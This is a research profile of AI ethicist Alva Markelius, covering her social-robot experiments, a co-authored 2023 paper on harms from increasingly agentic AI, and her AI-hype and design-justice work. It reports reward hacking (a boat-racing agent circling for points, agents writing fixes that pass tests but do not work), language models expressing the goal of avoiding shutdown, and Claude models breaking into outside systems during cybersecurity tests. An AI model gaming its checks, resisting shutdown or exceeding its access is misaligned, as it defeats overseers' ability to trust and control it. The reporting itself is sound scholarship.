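# Alva Markelius: career and research in AI ethics and social robotics

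## Education and first robotics research, 2019–2024

Alva Markelius is a doctoral researcher at the University of Cambridge who studies social robots, large language models and the ethics of combining the two. She works in the Affective Intelligence and Robotics Laboratory under Professor Hatice Gunes, where she currently researches robots for disabled students.

A social robot is built to interact with people through speech, gesture or expression, and human-robot interaction (HRI) is the study of how people and robots interact. A large language model (LLM), such as GPT-4, is an AI model that is trained on text and can hold open-ended conversations. Embodiment means having a physical body, which voice assistant software lacks. Markelius's first robot studies did not use LLMs. The robots spoke from a short script or babbled made-up words, and she and her co-authors wanted to know whether they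 could help people learn.

### From Gothenburg to Cambridge

Most of the dates in the table come from the shortened CV on Markelius's website. Two Cambridge pages titled *Alva Markelius*, one from the Department of Computer Science and Technology and one from the Centre for Human Inspired AI, confirm the doctorate, the laboratory and the supervisor. The CV does not list her stay at ETIS, a laboratory at CY Cergy Paris University. The evidence for the stay is a footnote in *A Human-Robot Mutual Learning System with Affect-Grounded Language Acquisition*, by Markelius, Sjöberg and colleagues (2023), which mentions an undergraduate research grant for the visit but no date.

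| Dates | Place | Degree or post |
|---|---|---|
| Sept 2019 – June 2022 | University of Gothenburg | BSc in cognitive science |
| Sept 2021 – June 2022 | Seoul National University | Exchange year in artificial intelligence |
| Nov 2021 – June 2022 | Human Factors Psychology Lab, Seoul National University | Research assistant (social robotics, virtual reality) |
| Undated, by 2023 | ETIS, CY Cergy Paris University | Research stay |
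| Aug 2022 – July 2024 | DICE Lab, University of Gothenburg | Research engineer |
| Sept 2022 – June 2024 | University of Cambridge | MSt in AI Ethics & Society |
| Oct 2024 – present | University of Cambridge | PhD candidate, Cambridge Trust Scholar |

Her master's degree and the Gothenburg job overlapped for almost two years, and her 2023 papers on robots list addresses in both cities. In the same period, she co-wrote a paper on harms from increasingly agentic algorithmic systems. In 2024, she co-founded EthicAI, a firm that advises organisations on AI ethics.

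In an interview for Women in AI Ethics' *#IamthefutureofAI* series, Markelius traced her interest to almost six years of work in a Swedish science-fiction bookshop and to her activism for women's rights, climate and social justice. She first did academic work on AI ethics in Seoul, in a project on bias in facial recognition, which led her to the Cambridge master's.

### Rewards that differ, and a robot that hands them out

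Both robot papers of 2023 are based on differential outcomes training, a learning method in which each correct answer earns its own reward. Suppose a patient has to learn when to take two pills: a blue one for cholesterol, due at night, and a pink one for blood pressure, due in the morning. The right answer about the blue pill always earns praise, and the right answer about the pink pill always earns money. After some rounds, the sight of the blue pill makes the patient expect praise, which has only ever followed the answer "night". This expectation works as a second cue, in addition to the memory of the rule. If both answers earn the same reward, or a random one, the patient expects the same thing from either pill and has no second cue.

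The example comes from *Differential Outcomes Training of Visuospatial Memory*, by Markelius, Sjöberg and colleagues (2023), in the *International Journal of Social Robotics*. Differential outcomes training is decades old. Psychologists have found the effect in animals, in children and in people with dementia, and a meta-analysis that the paper cites found it to be medium to large. Nobody had tried combining the method with a game and a robot. The practical motive was to help older patients keep up memory training, which they often abandon, though it may slow the progression from mild cognitive impairment (the clinical stage between normal ageing and dementia) to dementia. A robot companion might keep them going, provided it does not distract them from the task.

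The team tested this on 78 healthy adults aged 19 to 46, in sessions of about half an hour. Each participant looked at a grid of 25 cells on a laptop. Four, six or eight cells lit up white in turn, and the participant had to remember their positions. Red and blue cells appeared in between as distractors. Participants had to ignore the red cells and press the space bar for the blue ones. After a delay of several seconds, the program showed two, three or four cells, and the participant had five seconds to click the only one that had been white. A correct click earned one coin, three coins, one diamond or three diamonds. For half of the participants, each cell had a fixed reward, so the top right corner, for example, always earned one diamond. For the others, the program chose the reward at random.

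A third of the participants played alone. Another third played alongside Furhat, a robot head with an adjustable face and voice, and the rest saw a simulated Furhat on a monitor. After each trial, the robot commented on the result already shown on the screen, with lines such as "Wow, you got three diamonds!"

Participants with fixed rewards answered 72% of the trials correctly, compared with 65% for those with random rewards (p = .016). The robot had no significant effect on accuracy or on the size of the training effect. Markelius and colleagues conclude that the method works with or without a robot in the room.

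The conclusion holds on average, but the gain from fixed rewards varied more between robot conditions than it suggests. The gain was 15 percentage points with the simulated robot, about 3.4 points with the physical robot, and about the same with no robot. This variation may well be chance, because each of the six groups had around 13 people and the team had chosen the sample size to detect the overall training effect. Still, the results with the physical robot alone provide little evidence of a benefit.

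The other main result concerned stress and sense of control, which participants rated on five-point picture scales after each of the three levels. Those with the physical robot rated their stress at 2.7 on average, compared with 3.2 in both other groups. The paper reports this effect as significant, although its p-value of .056 is just above the team's threshold of .05. The difference was much clearer on the first and easiest level (2.2 compared with 3.0 and 3.2), which was also the only level where participants with the physical robot reported more control. Because everyone played the easiest level first, the authors say they cannot tell whether the robot's calming effect depends on the task being easy or was a novelty that wore off.

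None of the participants had a memory impairment, and one session is little evidence of whether a patient would still be training after six weeks. The paper also cites a study in which elderly people mostly disliked Furhat, along with that study's warning that a head without a body could frighten someone with dementia. The paper responds that familiarity may help and that people with mild impairment are the better group to start with. A follow-up at Koç University in Turkey, which Markelius describes on her project page, had about 60 people play the same game and varied whether the robot talked about their feelings, their performance, or both.

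Markelius and Sofia Sjöberg contributed equally to the first study. Markelius dates it to spring 2022, when, according to her CV, she was in Seoul. This is consistent with the contribution statement, which credits her with method, software, analysis and drafting, and Sjöberg and Martin Bergström with the investigation.

In the mutual-learning paper, the human takes care of a simulated version of Reachy, a humanoid robot with movable arms and antennae. The robot has three internal needs that grow over time. A cookie satisfies its hunger, a drink its thirst and a teddy bear its curiosity. The software computes the motivation to act on a need as *m = d + d × s*, where *d* is the gap between the need's present level and its ideal level and *s* is the strength of the matching object in the robot's view. A hungry robot is more motivated to satisfy its hunger when a cookie is in sight.

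When one of its needs crosses a threshold, the robot says a two-syllable word of the kind an eight-month-old babbles, such as "nana" or "wada". At first it chooses words at random. If the robot is hungry and says "nana", but the person holds out the drink, it looks down, lowers its antennae and makes a sad sound, and the software subtracts a point from "nana" as a word for hunger. If the robot says "wada" the next time it is hungry and gets the cookie, "wada" gains a point and the robot becomes more likely to use it for hunger. Meanwhile, the person tries to work out what the words mean. Zakaria Lemhaouri, Laura Cohen and Lola Cañamero had published this learning model in 2022. Markelius and colleagues added the differential outcomes: happy arm movements for hunger, nodding for thirst and wagging antennae for curiosity, each with its own beeps. In the control condition, the robot made the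 same three movements at random.

The pilot had six participants, three in each condition, who each spent about ten minutes at a laptop. The robot and human did not settle on a fully shared vocabulary in either condition. The robot collected a higher average reward with differential outcomes, but the paper reports no significance test, which would have been of little use with three people per condition. The abstract still refers to evidence that the training can improve the human's learning. The reward does not measure the human's learning separately, because the robot earns a point only when the person hands over the right object, so the score reflects the progress of both. The discussion section is more careful and recommends more participants and more rounds.

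The participants' survey answers may be the more useful result. They found the robot's sounds much easier to read as approval than its movements (4.7 against 3.7 on a five-point scale), which matters because the method depends on telling the rewards apart. Some tried to steer the robot by deliberately handing over a certain object for a certain word, while others felt the exercise lacked a purpose. The work remains a pilot, though by Markelius's account the paper was a finalist for the best-paper award at the International Conference on Social Robotics in Doha in December 2023.

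### Talking to drivers

The Gothenburg lab extended its work on feedback and stress to driving, this time with an LLM. Vinnova, Sweden's innovation agency, paid about one million kronor for the lab's project with Smart Eye, which makes driver-monitoring systems. These use cameras and other sensors to detect when a driver is drowsy, distracted or tense. The project ran from November 2023 to November 2024, according to Vinnova's record. The plan was for an LLM to respond to the driver with spoken advice, and perhaps later to give it a small robot head in the vehicle.

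In *Investigating the Mitigation of Stress in Autonomous and Non-autonomous Vehicles*, Markelius, Lou and colleagues (2025) put people in a driving simulator and had GPT-4 comment on dangerous situations in short or long messages. They measured stress through participants' own ratings and a physiological stress index. Short messages were associated with less stress when participants drove themselves, and long messages were when the car drove itself. Eye tracking supported the result for manual driving, as drivers' gaze wandered less with short messages. Participants also found the comments more relevant when visibility was poor or the danger was close.

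A plausible explanation is that people have little attention to spare while driving but want to know what is going on when the car drives itself. Markelius and colleagues call the study exploratory, and the findings in its abstract compare one kind of message with another, so they do not settle whether a talking car is better than a silent one. The successor project (2025–2027, according to the University of Gothenburg's *I-AIMS2* page) is meant to test an LLM called Sheila-Guard in simulators and a real demonstrator car, and to find the limits within which it is safe to use.

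### Testing whether AI understands objects

At Cambridge, Markelius also worked on how to find out what an AI system can do. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's *RECOG-AI* project ran from 2021 to 2023 with funding from DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense. Its method draws on cognitive psychology and psychometrics, the science of measuring mental abilities. The researchers start from a capability, such as object permanence, the knowledge that a thing still exists when it is out of sight. They translate it into a skill, such as finding a hidden reward, then design separate tests of that skill, each with many versions that differ only on the surface. A system may pass a single test by picking up on an accidental feature of it, so the pattern of passes and failures across the whole battery is better evidence of whether the system has the capability.

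Markelius mainly helped to design the tests for affordances, the actions that an object or place makes possible for a particular agent. A low wall, for example, affords climbing to an adult but not to a toddler. Because affordances depend on what the agent can do, the team wanted tests in which the agent acts and learns. They built these in *The Animal-AI Environment* (2023), a simulated 3D arena modelled on classic animal psychology set-ups. She also helped to generate many variations of each task using code. Rutar, Markelius and colleagues published the tasks under the name GIBSONA in *General interaction battery* (*Cognitive Systems Research*, 2025).

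Rutar, Markelius and colleagues (2025) provide the theory in a companion paper from March 2025, *Cognitive Science-Inspired Evaluation of Core Capabilities for Object Understanding in AI*. They divide object understanding into three capabilities: separating a scene into distinct things, grouping parts by how objects behave, and seeing what one can do with objects (their affordances). The three work together in people and animals, but they find that AI benchmarks can detect only single capabilities, not a system's failure to combine them. If a test of affordances gives the agent objects that are already separated, it removes much of the task, and a high score is weaker evidence of object understanding than it seems. On her project page, Markelius connects this lack of validity to a wider gap between the "hype" about AI achievements and the reality.

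## The 2023 paper on harms from increasingly agentic systems

While she was helping to design those tests, Markelius also co-wrote a paper on what could go wrong as AI systems need less human direction. *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, by Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023), appeared as a preprint in February and was presented in Chicago that June at FAccT, a computing conference on fairness, accountability and transparency. The text discusses GPT-4 and AutoGPT, which both came out in March, so the authors kept revising it after the preprint appeared.

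The paper addresses the FATE community, researchers who study fairness, accountability, transparency and ethics in algorithms. They had documented many harms from systems already in use, in areas such as policing and health care, and had begun to call for anticipating harms too. Chan and colleagues wanted them to also anticipate harms from systems that pursue goals with little supervision.

### Authors and credits

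Markelius is listed third of 22 authors, but her position does not indicate rank. A footnote credits eleven authors with major contributions to the writing. Nine of them, including Markelius, have no other credit and appear in random order. Alan Chan, David Krueger and Tegan Maharaj are also credited for the project's direction and framing. The credits give no further detail, so it is impossible to tell which passages Markelius wrote.

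According to her *Curriculum Vitae*, Markelius took part in a reading and discussion fellowship at the Cambridge AI Safety Hub in 2022, which covered topics such as AI capabilities and interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model). She was active in the university's AI Ethics Society, which she later led. It is unknown whether either led to the paper, but she knew both fields it tries to connect.

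Chan was a doctoral student at Mila, an AI institute in Montreal, and a visiting researcher at Cambridge, according to the Bennett School's *Alan Chan*. Krueger, who worked at Cambridge when the paper came out, was one of his two doctoral advisers, according to MATS's *Alan Chan*. GovAI's *Alan Chan* now lists him as a Senior Research Fellow who studies how to govern AI agents. Krueger is an assistant professor at the University of Montreal and holds a research chair at Mila, according to CIFAR's *David Krueger*. He also founded Evitable, a nonprofit that educates the public about the risks of AI, according to Democracy Now!'s *David Krueger*.

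The publication list in Markelius's CV, which runs to 2025, contains no other paper with Chan or Krueger. The two continued to work together, and Mila's author list for *Visibility into AI Agents* includes both of them but not Markelius.

### Four characteristics of agency

Chan and colleagues treat agency as a matter of degree. They name four characteristics and attribute more agency to systems that have more of them, particularly in combination.

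- Underspecification: how far the system can accomplish a goal without its operators or designers spelling out how.
- Directness of impact: how far its actions affect the world without a human mediating or intervening.
- Goal-directedness: how far it acts as if someone had designed or trained it to achieve a particular quantifiable objective.
- Long-term planning: how far its design or training leads it to make decisions that depend on one another over time, or predictions over a long period.

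The paper's example is a literature review. With a search engine, a person types the queries, clicks on results, reads the papers, looks through bibliographies, takes notes and edits the text. A more agentic system needs only the topic to look through related work on the internet and compile the review by itself. WebGPT, an OpenAI model that could browse the web, was already able to do this to some extent.

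In the second case, the user leaves the method open (underspecification) and does not step in between searches (directness of impact). The other two characteristics fit too, although the paper does not say so. The system works towards a finished review, and what it opens next may depend on what it has just read, whereas a search engine answers one query at a time. Chan and colleagues add that the user would not be able to specify which papers are relevant.

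The pattern comes from principal-agent theory in economics, in which a principal delegates a task to an agent with different information and incentives. Here the human is the principal and the algorithmic system is the agent. Chan and colleagues chose the word "agency" to counter the view that developers fully control how their systems behave. They distinguish agency from bugs and leave out consciousness and moral agency.

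Chan and colleagues treat agency as a scale with no cut-off, yet they write that factory robots are autonomous "but do not have agency", because their actions affect only the product they are making. A factory robot acts without a human in between, so on such a scale it should have at least a little agency. The researchers also do not explain how to weigh one characteristic against another, which matters for the legal threshold they propose later.

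### Why they expected agency to grow

The paper's case rests partly on developments up to 2023. Before 2013, reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to maximise a numerical reward, had mostly worked in simple domains. Combined with deep learning, it then produced superhuman players of Go and several video games. DreamerV3 learned to collect diamonds in Minecraft without human examples, and Cicero reached human level in Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation. Google also used reinforcement learning to control data-centre cooling, and YouTube, Meta and Spotify used it to recommend content.

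The other part concerns incentives. A system that needs less human intervention is cheaper to run. It may also find better solutions because it is not restricted to methods people know. Chan and colleagues point to move 37 in AlphaGo's match against the Go champion Lee Sedol, which confused observers. Militaries may fear falling behind an adversary whose systems do not wait for human decisions, and one country's advance could push others into an unsafe race. Researchers, companies and states also compete for prestige. The paper quotes Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, saying that "the prospect of discovery is too sweet", despite his fears about political misuse.

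Regulation did little to limit the development of agentic systems in 2023. The draft EU AI Act sorted systems by use and type of data, the UK regulated by sector, and neither covered such development specifically. This account is now out of date. GovAI lists work by Chan on the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, whose signatories commit to describing how they intend their models to behave.

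Agency could also emerge without anyone building it in. For example, adding "let's think step-by-step" to a prompt greatly improved language models' sequential reasoning, which helps with long tasks.

### The harms

Many of the anticipated harms are systemic and delayed. Each decision looks trivial, and the damage appears only in the aggregate. Chan and colleagues cite evidence that a single rent-setting algorithm may have helped to push up rents across the US. Their more agentic example is a recommendation system trained for long-term engagement, which can raise its score by finding what a user likes or by changing it. A system that optimises over months has a stronger incentive to change the user's preferences. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence on social media's effects on mental health and polarisation is mixed.

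They also fear that people will lose the ability to govern themselves collectively. A society might hand taxation policy to a system outright, or separate groups might each delegate a little more because it benefits them, without any group finding the overall risk large enough to worry about. Taking the power back could be hard. Specifying the right objective is difficult, and even a system trained on the right one may behave differently in a new environment. Citizens would also struggle to understand a long chain of automated decisions, and the philosopher Seth Lazar argues that political authority loses legitimacy when people cannot know the reasons for its decisions.

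Power could instead concentrate in the "coding elite", a term from the sociologists Jenna Burrell and Marion Fourcade for the developers, technology executives, investors and computer science professors who control the algorithms. Chan and colleagues reason that scaling up models increases their agency and takes resources that large companies have. They add that more agentic systems could take over work that algorithms could not yet do, such as running a business.

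Two further problems come from machine learning itself. The first is reward hacking, in which a system scores well in a way its designers did not intend. One system trained on the boat-racing game CoastRunners left the course and turned in circles, collecting points without finishing the race. Similar behavior in finance or health care could be very harmful. The second problem is instrumental goals, such as acquiring money, which help a system achieve many other goals. In 2022, Perez and colleagues found that more reinforcement learning could make a language model more likely to express such goals, including the goal of persuading its operator not to shut it off. Chan and colleagues treat this only as a reason for caution, because expressing a goal is different from pursuing it.

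The evidence for these harms is uneven. Reward hacking was already well documented in 2023, but the loss of collective self-government was an extrapolation from incentives.

### Proposed remedies

Auditors usually examine systems already in use, so Chan and colleagues recommend small experiments and simulations before release. A harm that appears in these tests deserves further study, but finding none does not prove that the system is safe. They also suggest documenting what a system seems to be optimising for and developing metrics for agency.

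They also suggest that governments could limit and track developers' use of computing power, although tracking would create serious privacy risks. Governments could review algorithms before release, as the US reviews drugs. They could also set a threshold of agency above which a system may not operate in sectors such as energy, finance, health care, criminal justice or the military. The threshold is the most distinctive proposal and the furthest from being put into practice, because it would need an agreed way of measuring agency and the paper offers only the four characteristics.

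### Three objections

Critics of the language of AI agency call such agency a myth that hides the people responsible and the often exploited workers whose labour AI depends on. Chan and colleagues share this concern but defend the language, arguing that people who rule out AI agency by definition will not notice when they are handing over their own agency. They argue that humans remain responsible, much as an employer can be liable for negligent hiring when an employee causes harm. They want attention paid to company culture and economic incentives as well as to individual developers.

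This works as a conceptual answer, but whether talk of agency leads the public to excuse companies is an empirical question. The paper has a little evidence on it from a survey in which respondents mostly held developers, not fictional AI robots, morally responsible. Markelius returns to the related issue of anthropomorphism, attributing human traits to machines, in later work.

Chan and colleagues see a need to prepare for more agentic systems, though they explicitly do not predict much more agentic ones soon. They claim only that continued scaling would probably produce "appreciably more agentic" systems, because performance improves predictably with computing power and data. They accept the technical difficulties, such as language models' poor planning in 2023. Sceptics might add that AI researchers have been overoptimistic before, and that companies might not deploy systems that fail.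 Chan and colleagues reply that hype and investment have repeatedly put faulty systems into use, often harming marginalised groups.

The charge of techno-determinism is that predicting more agentic AI makes it seem inevitable, which excuses its developers and discourages regulation. Chan and colleagues answer that a person can campaign to ban a technology and still work on reducing its harms in case the campaign fails. They concede that such work can add to the impression of inevitability and recommend careful framing, which is a weak safeguard. The paper's analysis is a better defence because most of the forces it identifies are profit, military rivalry, prestige and weak regulation, all of which people can change. Still, the prediction that current barriers will be "surpassed or ignored in the pressure to deploy" sounds close to the determinism the paper rejects.

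### The forecast against METR's measurements

The closest thing to a running test of the forecast comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Its measure, the time horizon, is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, skilled professionals first attempt the tasks, which are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR then fits a curve to each model's results, which one can write as

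*P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)*

where *P* is the chance of success, *t* the time the task takes a human, *h* the model's time horizon and *b* how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is 50%.

In March 2025, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced METR's time horizon measure and put the horizon of the best models at about 50 minutes. It had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019, a rate that METR (2026) reproduced in January with more tasks. Later models improved faster than that. METR gives GPT-5, which it added to its list in August 2025, a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, whereas the old rate would have led to only about 80 minutes by then. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) extended the measurements to much longer and more open-ended tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. *METR's Updated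 Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), Newsroom America's summary of an MIT Technology Review article, reports that models were still improving exponentially on tasks where a program can check the answer, and puts the doubling time on METR's earlier plot at four months.

The 2023 paper was therefore right that systems would become more agentic and, if anything, too cautious about how quickly. The doubt about planning that its authors took seriously has held up poorly, at least for software.

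Some of this depends on how METR measures time horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that allowing for uncertainty in the human times changed doubling times by less than 10%. The horizons were much less certain, and a systematic error in the human times could shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks that take humans 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI, so a model can cross that range with little real improvement. The growth since March 2025 is above that range, so it is harder to dismiss for this reason.

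A time horizon also covers only part of what Chan and colleagues mean by agency. METR gives a model a clear goal and leaves the method open, which matches underspecification, and long tasks usually require planning. But the horizon measures task difficulty, and METR warns against reading it as how long an AI can act on its own. It does not measure directness of impact, which depends on how much people let a system do unsupervised.

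Progress is also less clear on tasks where answers can't be checked automatically. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America. Even there, newer models such as Opus 5.5 had risen from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar" within a year.

Reward hacking has become a routine problem for evaluators. METR uses language models and keyword searches to look for it in its test runs, and several people review the suspicious runs before METR publishes a result.

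### Later research

Chan has taken up several of the paper's proposals. GovAI lists his work on identifiers for AI systems, analysis of incidents involving agents, and measures of how far AI has automated AI research.

*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026), a Microsoft study based on interviews with 17 experienced software developers, 12 of them at Microsoft, also appears to cite the paper. It does so to support the point that reward hacking can produce the right output for the wrong reasons, so people have to check how an agent worked as well as what it produced. This idea of reward hacking is narrower than the one in the 2023 paper, where the main example was a boat that never finished its race.

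In the interviews, developers described configuring agents in advance, planning with them, watching them work and reviewing the results. They aimed for efficient rather than perfect oversight, and some treated passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct. This is risky with a system that hacks its reward. Dhanorkar and colleagues cite other research in which agents wrote fixes that passed the tests but did not work.

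## AI hype and language models in robots, 2023–2024

Markelius's two main publications from her master's years are about how people talk about AI and what changes when a language model speaks through a robot. Anthropomorphism, the habit of seeing human traits in machines, is important in both.

In *The mechanisms of AI hype and its planetary and social costs*, published in *AI and Ethics*, Markelius, Wright and three colleagues (2024) define AI hype as a trending global fixation on AI technologies, ideas and investments. They compare the current wave with earlier ones. In 1965, Herbert Simon predicted that machines would be able to do any human work within twenty years. Progress stalled soon afterwards and funding became scarce, a period known as an "AI winter". They consider the current hype larger than any before it, and cite an estimate that generative AI attracted $14.2 billion in funding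 in the first six months of 2023, compared with $2.5 billion in all of 2022.

The paper sets aside the question of whether the hype exceeds AI's real potential. This avoids an argument about capabilities, but it makes the harms hard to judge. Electricity used by a useful system has some benefit, while electricity used by a useless one is wasted, and the paper's definition of hype covers both. The paper also departs from that definition in the part on jobs, where it uses "hyped" to mean "overstated".

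### Four mechanisms

People anthropomorphise AI quickly, sometimes after brief exposure to a chatbot. Companies often design products to encourage this because it makes them more pleasant to use and easier to sell. Adriana Placani had already argued that anthropomorphism exaggerates what AI can do and distorts moral judgements about it. Markelius and colleagues add that a chatbot that seems like a person also seems self-sufficient, so users are less likely to think of the workers who prepare its training data or the power and water it needs. Companies could also use this apparent independence to avoid responsibility for harm.

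People exaggerate their AI expertise because they feel pressure to keep up. In a survey that Markelius and colleagues cite, 40% of employees aged 18 to 26 exaggerated their knowledge of AI. If people believe that technological progress is unstoppable and society has to adapt, claiming AI skills becomes a way to protect their jobs. The paper compares this with self-proclaimed COVID-19 experts, but its example is the Stanford professor John Ioannidis, who, according to the paper, expected no more than 10,000 deaths in the US. Because he had credentials, the case illustrates overconfidence more than false expertise.

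Governments fear missing out too. Talk of an AI arms race between the US and China presents commercial products as national assets, which gives the industry an argument against regulation. Markelius and colleagues draw on Bareis and Katzenbach, who compared the official AI strategies of the US, China, Germany and France. All four governments described AI as inevitable, though the German strategy emphasised manufacturing and the Chinese one social order. Markelius and colleagues want someone to establish whether missing out would do any harm and, if so, whether it would do as much as feared.

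The last mechanism is overuse of the term "AI", which helps to sell products that do not work. The paper's example is hiring software that supposedly judges a candidate's personality from a 30-second video, regardless of what the candidate says. Markelius and colleagues think such software is closer to a random number generator than to a reliable test.

Markelius and colleagues support all four mechanisms mostly with examples. They do not measure how much each contributes, and they say their list is incomplete.

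### Costs and advice

Markelius and colleagues concede that data centres use little water for cooling compared with power generation or irrigation, but argue that the local effects can be severe. During the Taiwanese drought of 2021, for example, the chip manufacturer TSMC ordered water by the truckload. They also cite water shortages near a US National Security Agency data centre in Utah. This is weak evidence about AI hype, because the centre serves an intelligence agency and research on its water use goes back to 2015.

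One of the paper's electricity figures is wrong. Markelius and colleagues write that ChatGPT used as much electricity in January 2023 as 175,000 Danish families use in a year, and cite a newspaper article. The number appears to come from an estimate by Kasper Groes Albin Ludvigsen, reposted as Riyo Analytics' *ChatGPT’s electricity consumption* (2023). Ludvigsen took the measured electricity use per query of BLOOM, a model about the size of GPT-3, and assumed that ChatGPT used between half as much and the same amount. He then multiplied this by one to ten queries for each of an estimated 590 million visits. The result was 1.2 to 23.4 million kilowatt-hours, or the monthly use of 8,762 to 175,234 Danes. Somewhere between the estimate and the paper, "people" was changed to "families" and "month" to "year", so the paper's figure is at least twelve times Ludvigsen's highest estimate.

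Ludvigsen's assumptions imply about 2 to 4 watt-hours per query. Epoch AI, a research group, later estimated about 0.3 watt-hours, partly because models and hardware had become more efficient. Markelius and colleagues point out that total consumption can still grow if people use AI more.

Investment in AI also takes money that companies could spend elsewhere. The accounting firm KPMG committed $2 billion to generative AI, and Ernst & Young committed $1.4 billion. Markelius and colleagues would prefer more spending on making existing models efficient and on training staff. They add that companies put only a small share of machine learning projects into use, but the poll they cite dates from 2022 and covers machine learning in general, so it is a poor guide to generative AI.

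They argue that jobs are at risk whether or not the technology works. If it works, many clerical and customer service workers may lose their jobs, which would widen the gap between rich and poor. If it fails, companies afraid of falling behind may still cut staff and leave the remaining employees with poor tools.

People also lose skills that they stop practising. Pilots became worse at flying and navigating as automation took over these tasks, and half of the 914 soldiers who took one military course failed the navigation part. Markelius and colleagues expect generative AI to have a broader effect because people in almost any occupation can hand over thinking tasks to it. Workers who no longer know their subject also cannot check the AI's answers.

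Language models produce false statements in the same confident tone as true ones. Lawyers have submitted a brief citing court cases that a chatbot had invented, and an Air Canada customer won a claim after the airline's chatbot misstated its policy. Some of the text these models generate ends up online, where developers collect it to train the next models, so errors can accumulate.

The paper's advice is mainly for organisations. The authors advise managers to ask why they need AI and what else they could do with the money, to check the knowledge of anyone who offers expertise, and to find out about the labour, energy and materials behind a product. They advise designers to ask whether an application has to seem human. They also announce recommendations for regulators, but offer little beyond support for disclosing which energy sources AI relies on.

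### Two views of agency and risk

Markelius and colleagues think some warnings about AI feed the hype. They write that the Future of Life Institute's 2023 open letter, which called for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, contributed to the hype, along with similar calls "ostensibly motivated by positive intentions". They are also wary when executives such as OpenAI's Sam Altman call for regulation, because a company that defines the risk can present itself as the solution.

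Markelius and colleagues cite the Princeton researcher Arvind Narayanan, who called the case for AI as an existential threat a "tower of fallacies". By their account, he argued that technical limits were slowing progress towards artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people across most intellectual tasks) and that nobody had real-world evidence of AI going rogue. He expected harm to come from people misusing AI. Markelius and colleagues add that speculation about a distant rogue AI draws attention away from surveillance, misinformation and security flaws, though they allow that discussing it could have some value.

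In the agentic-systems paper that Markelius had co-written a year earlier, Chan and colleagues insist that AI agency "is not a myth", using "agency" narrowly to mean pursuing goals with little human direction, without implying consciousness. The emphasis is different in the hype paper, where the idea of AI as "increasingly agentic entities" is treated as a result of anthropomorphism and the perception of AI as autonomous is called "faulty".

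This conflict is partly about words. A system can work for hours without supervision and still depend on data workers, power stations and the company that runs it. Markelius and colleagues and Chan and colleagues all reject the idea that a machine exists independently of these.

The disagreement about risk is more substantial. Chan and colleagues expect some harm from systems that nobody misuses, because a system may pursue its objective in a way its designers did not foresee. They also expected further scaling to produce more agentic systems, and METR's results have since supported this. In September 2026, Anthropic reported four incidents in which a configuration error gave its Claude models internet access during cybersecurity tests and they broke into real outside systems. The company judged this behaviour to be misaligned. The lack of real-world evidence is therefore a much weaker argument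 than in 2023. Still, the models caused harm while working on a task people had set, which is closer to what Chan and colleagues described than to a machine with plans of its own.

Both papers say that humans remain responsible and that commercial and military competition drives the spread of AI. Chan and colleagues also warn against over-hyping models, but say that people who understate what AI can do will fail to anticipate its harms. The hype paper does not warn about understatement. Markelius is the only author the papers share, and with so many co-authors, the difference does not show that she changed her mind.

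### An objection to the word "hype"

Blix and Glimmer argue in *Deflating “Hype” Won’t Save Us* that "hype" is the wrong word for the problem with the AI industry because it draws attention to whether a product works and away from what its owners want it for. Surveillance software that flags the wrong people still frightens anyone who could be flagged next, so a government that wants to suppress speech has little reason to fix it. Employers can use the threat of automation to hold down wages even if the software does worse work than their staff. Blix and Glimmer think ending the exaggeration would solve hardly any of these problems.

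They criticise a general way of talking about AI, not Markelius's paper, and define hype more narrowly than the paper does, as a false promise about what a tool can do. Markelius and colleagues also discuss surveillance and expect job losses even from disappointing tools. But the objection does apply to their advice. A manager who asks whether the company really needs AI may conclude that it does, because it lowers wages.

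### A robot designed by its users

Markelius asked potential users whether AI should seem human in a single-author study. The study grew out of her master's dissertation, according to *LLMs + HRI*, a page on her website. She released the study as a preprint in 2024 and published it in *Oxford Intersections*, an Oxford University Press series, in 2025.

Researchers had already documented harm from LLM chatbots, such as emotional dependence on the companion app Replika. In *An Empirical Design Justice Approach to Identifying Ethical Considerations*, Markelius (2024) investigates whether a body could make such problems worse. She starts from the embodiment hypothesis, the idea that a robot's physical presence makes communication richer and more social. A review she cites found effects of embodiment in almost all the studies it covered. In her own memory-game experiment, the physical robot had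 seemed to lower stress but had not improved accuracy. Trust is another concern. Chan and colleagues cite a study in which people in an emergency followed a robot into further danger.

The method is design justice, in which designers consider who benefits from a design, whom it harms and who takes part in it, and give the people affected a leading role. Markelius contrasts it with consultations in which users choose superficial traits while the company makes the important decisions. Her participants therefore designed the robot's terms of service and their relationship with it, as well as its face and voice.

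The robot was Furhat, the head with a projected face used in the memory-game study. Its camera follows a person's face, and GPT-3.5-turbo generated its side of the conversation. A new design tool from the manufacturer let participants choose from 27 faces and more than 40 languages, adjust traits such as warmth and write a backstory. The tool passed these choices to the model as instructions, which shaped the robot's words and expressions.

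Nine people aged 18 to 40, five women and four men, took part in Gothenburg. Markelius deliberately included indigenous, queer and disabled people. Each participant attended three individual sessions over two weeks and imagined a robot that might be part of their life a few times a week, for a purpose of their choice. In the first session they designed its traits, and in the other two they worked on issues such as data collection, consent and how much autonomy it should have. They reasoned aloud as they designed, and had an open conversation with the robot in every session. Markelius interviewed them after the last session. She then looked for themes in the recordings and grouped the ethical concerns under four headings.

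### Interaction, co-design, terms of service and relationship

The conversations upset six of the nine participants to some extent. One almost cried because the exchange felt so empty, and another felt "angry and betrayed" when the robot mentioned other friends but would not talk about them. Five complained that the robot talked too much or did not let them speak. This reminded one woman of people talking over her, which she considered especially common for women. An autistic participant found the robot's constant eye contact uncomfortable.

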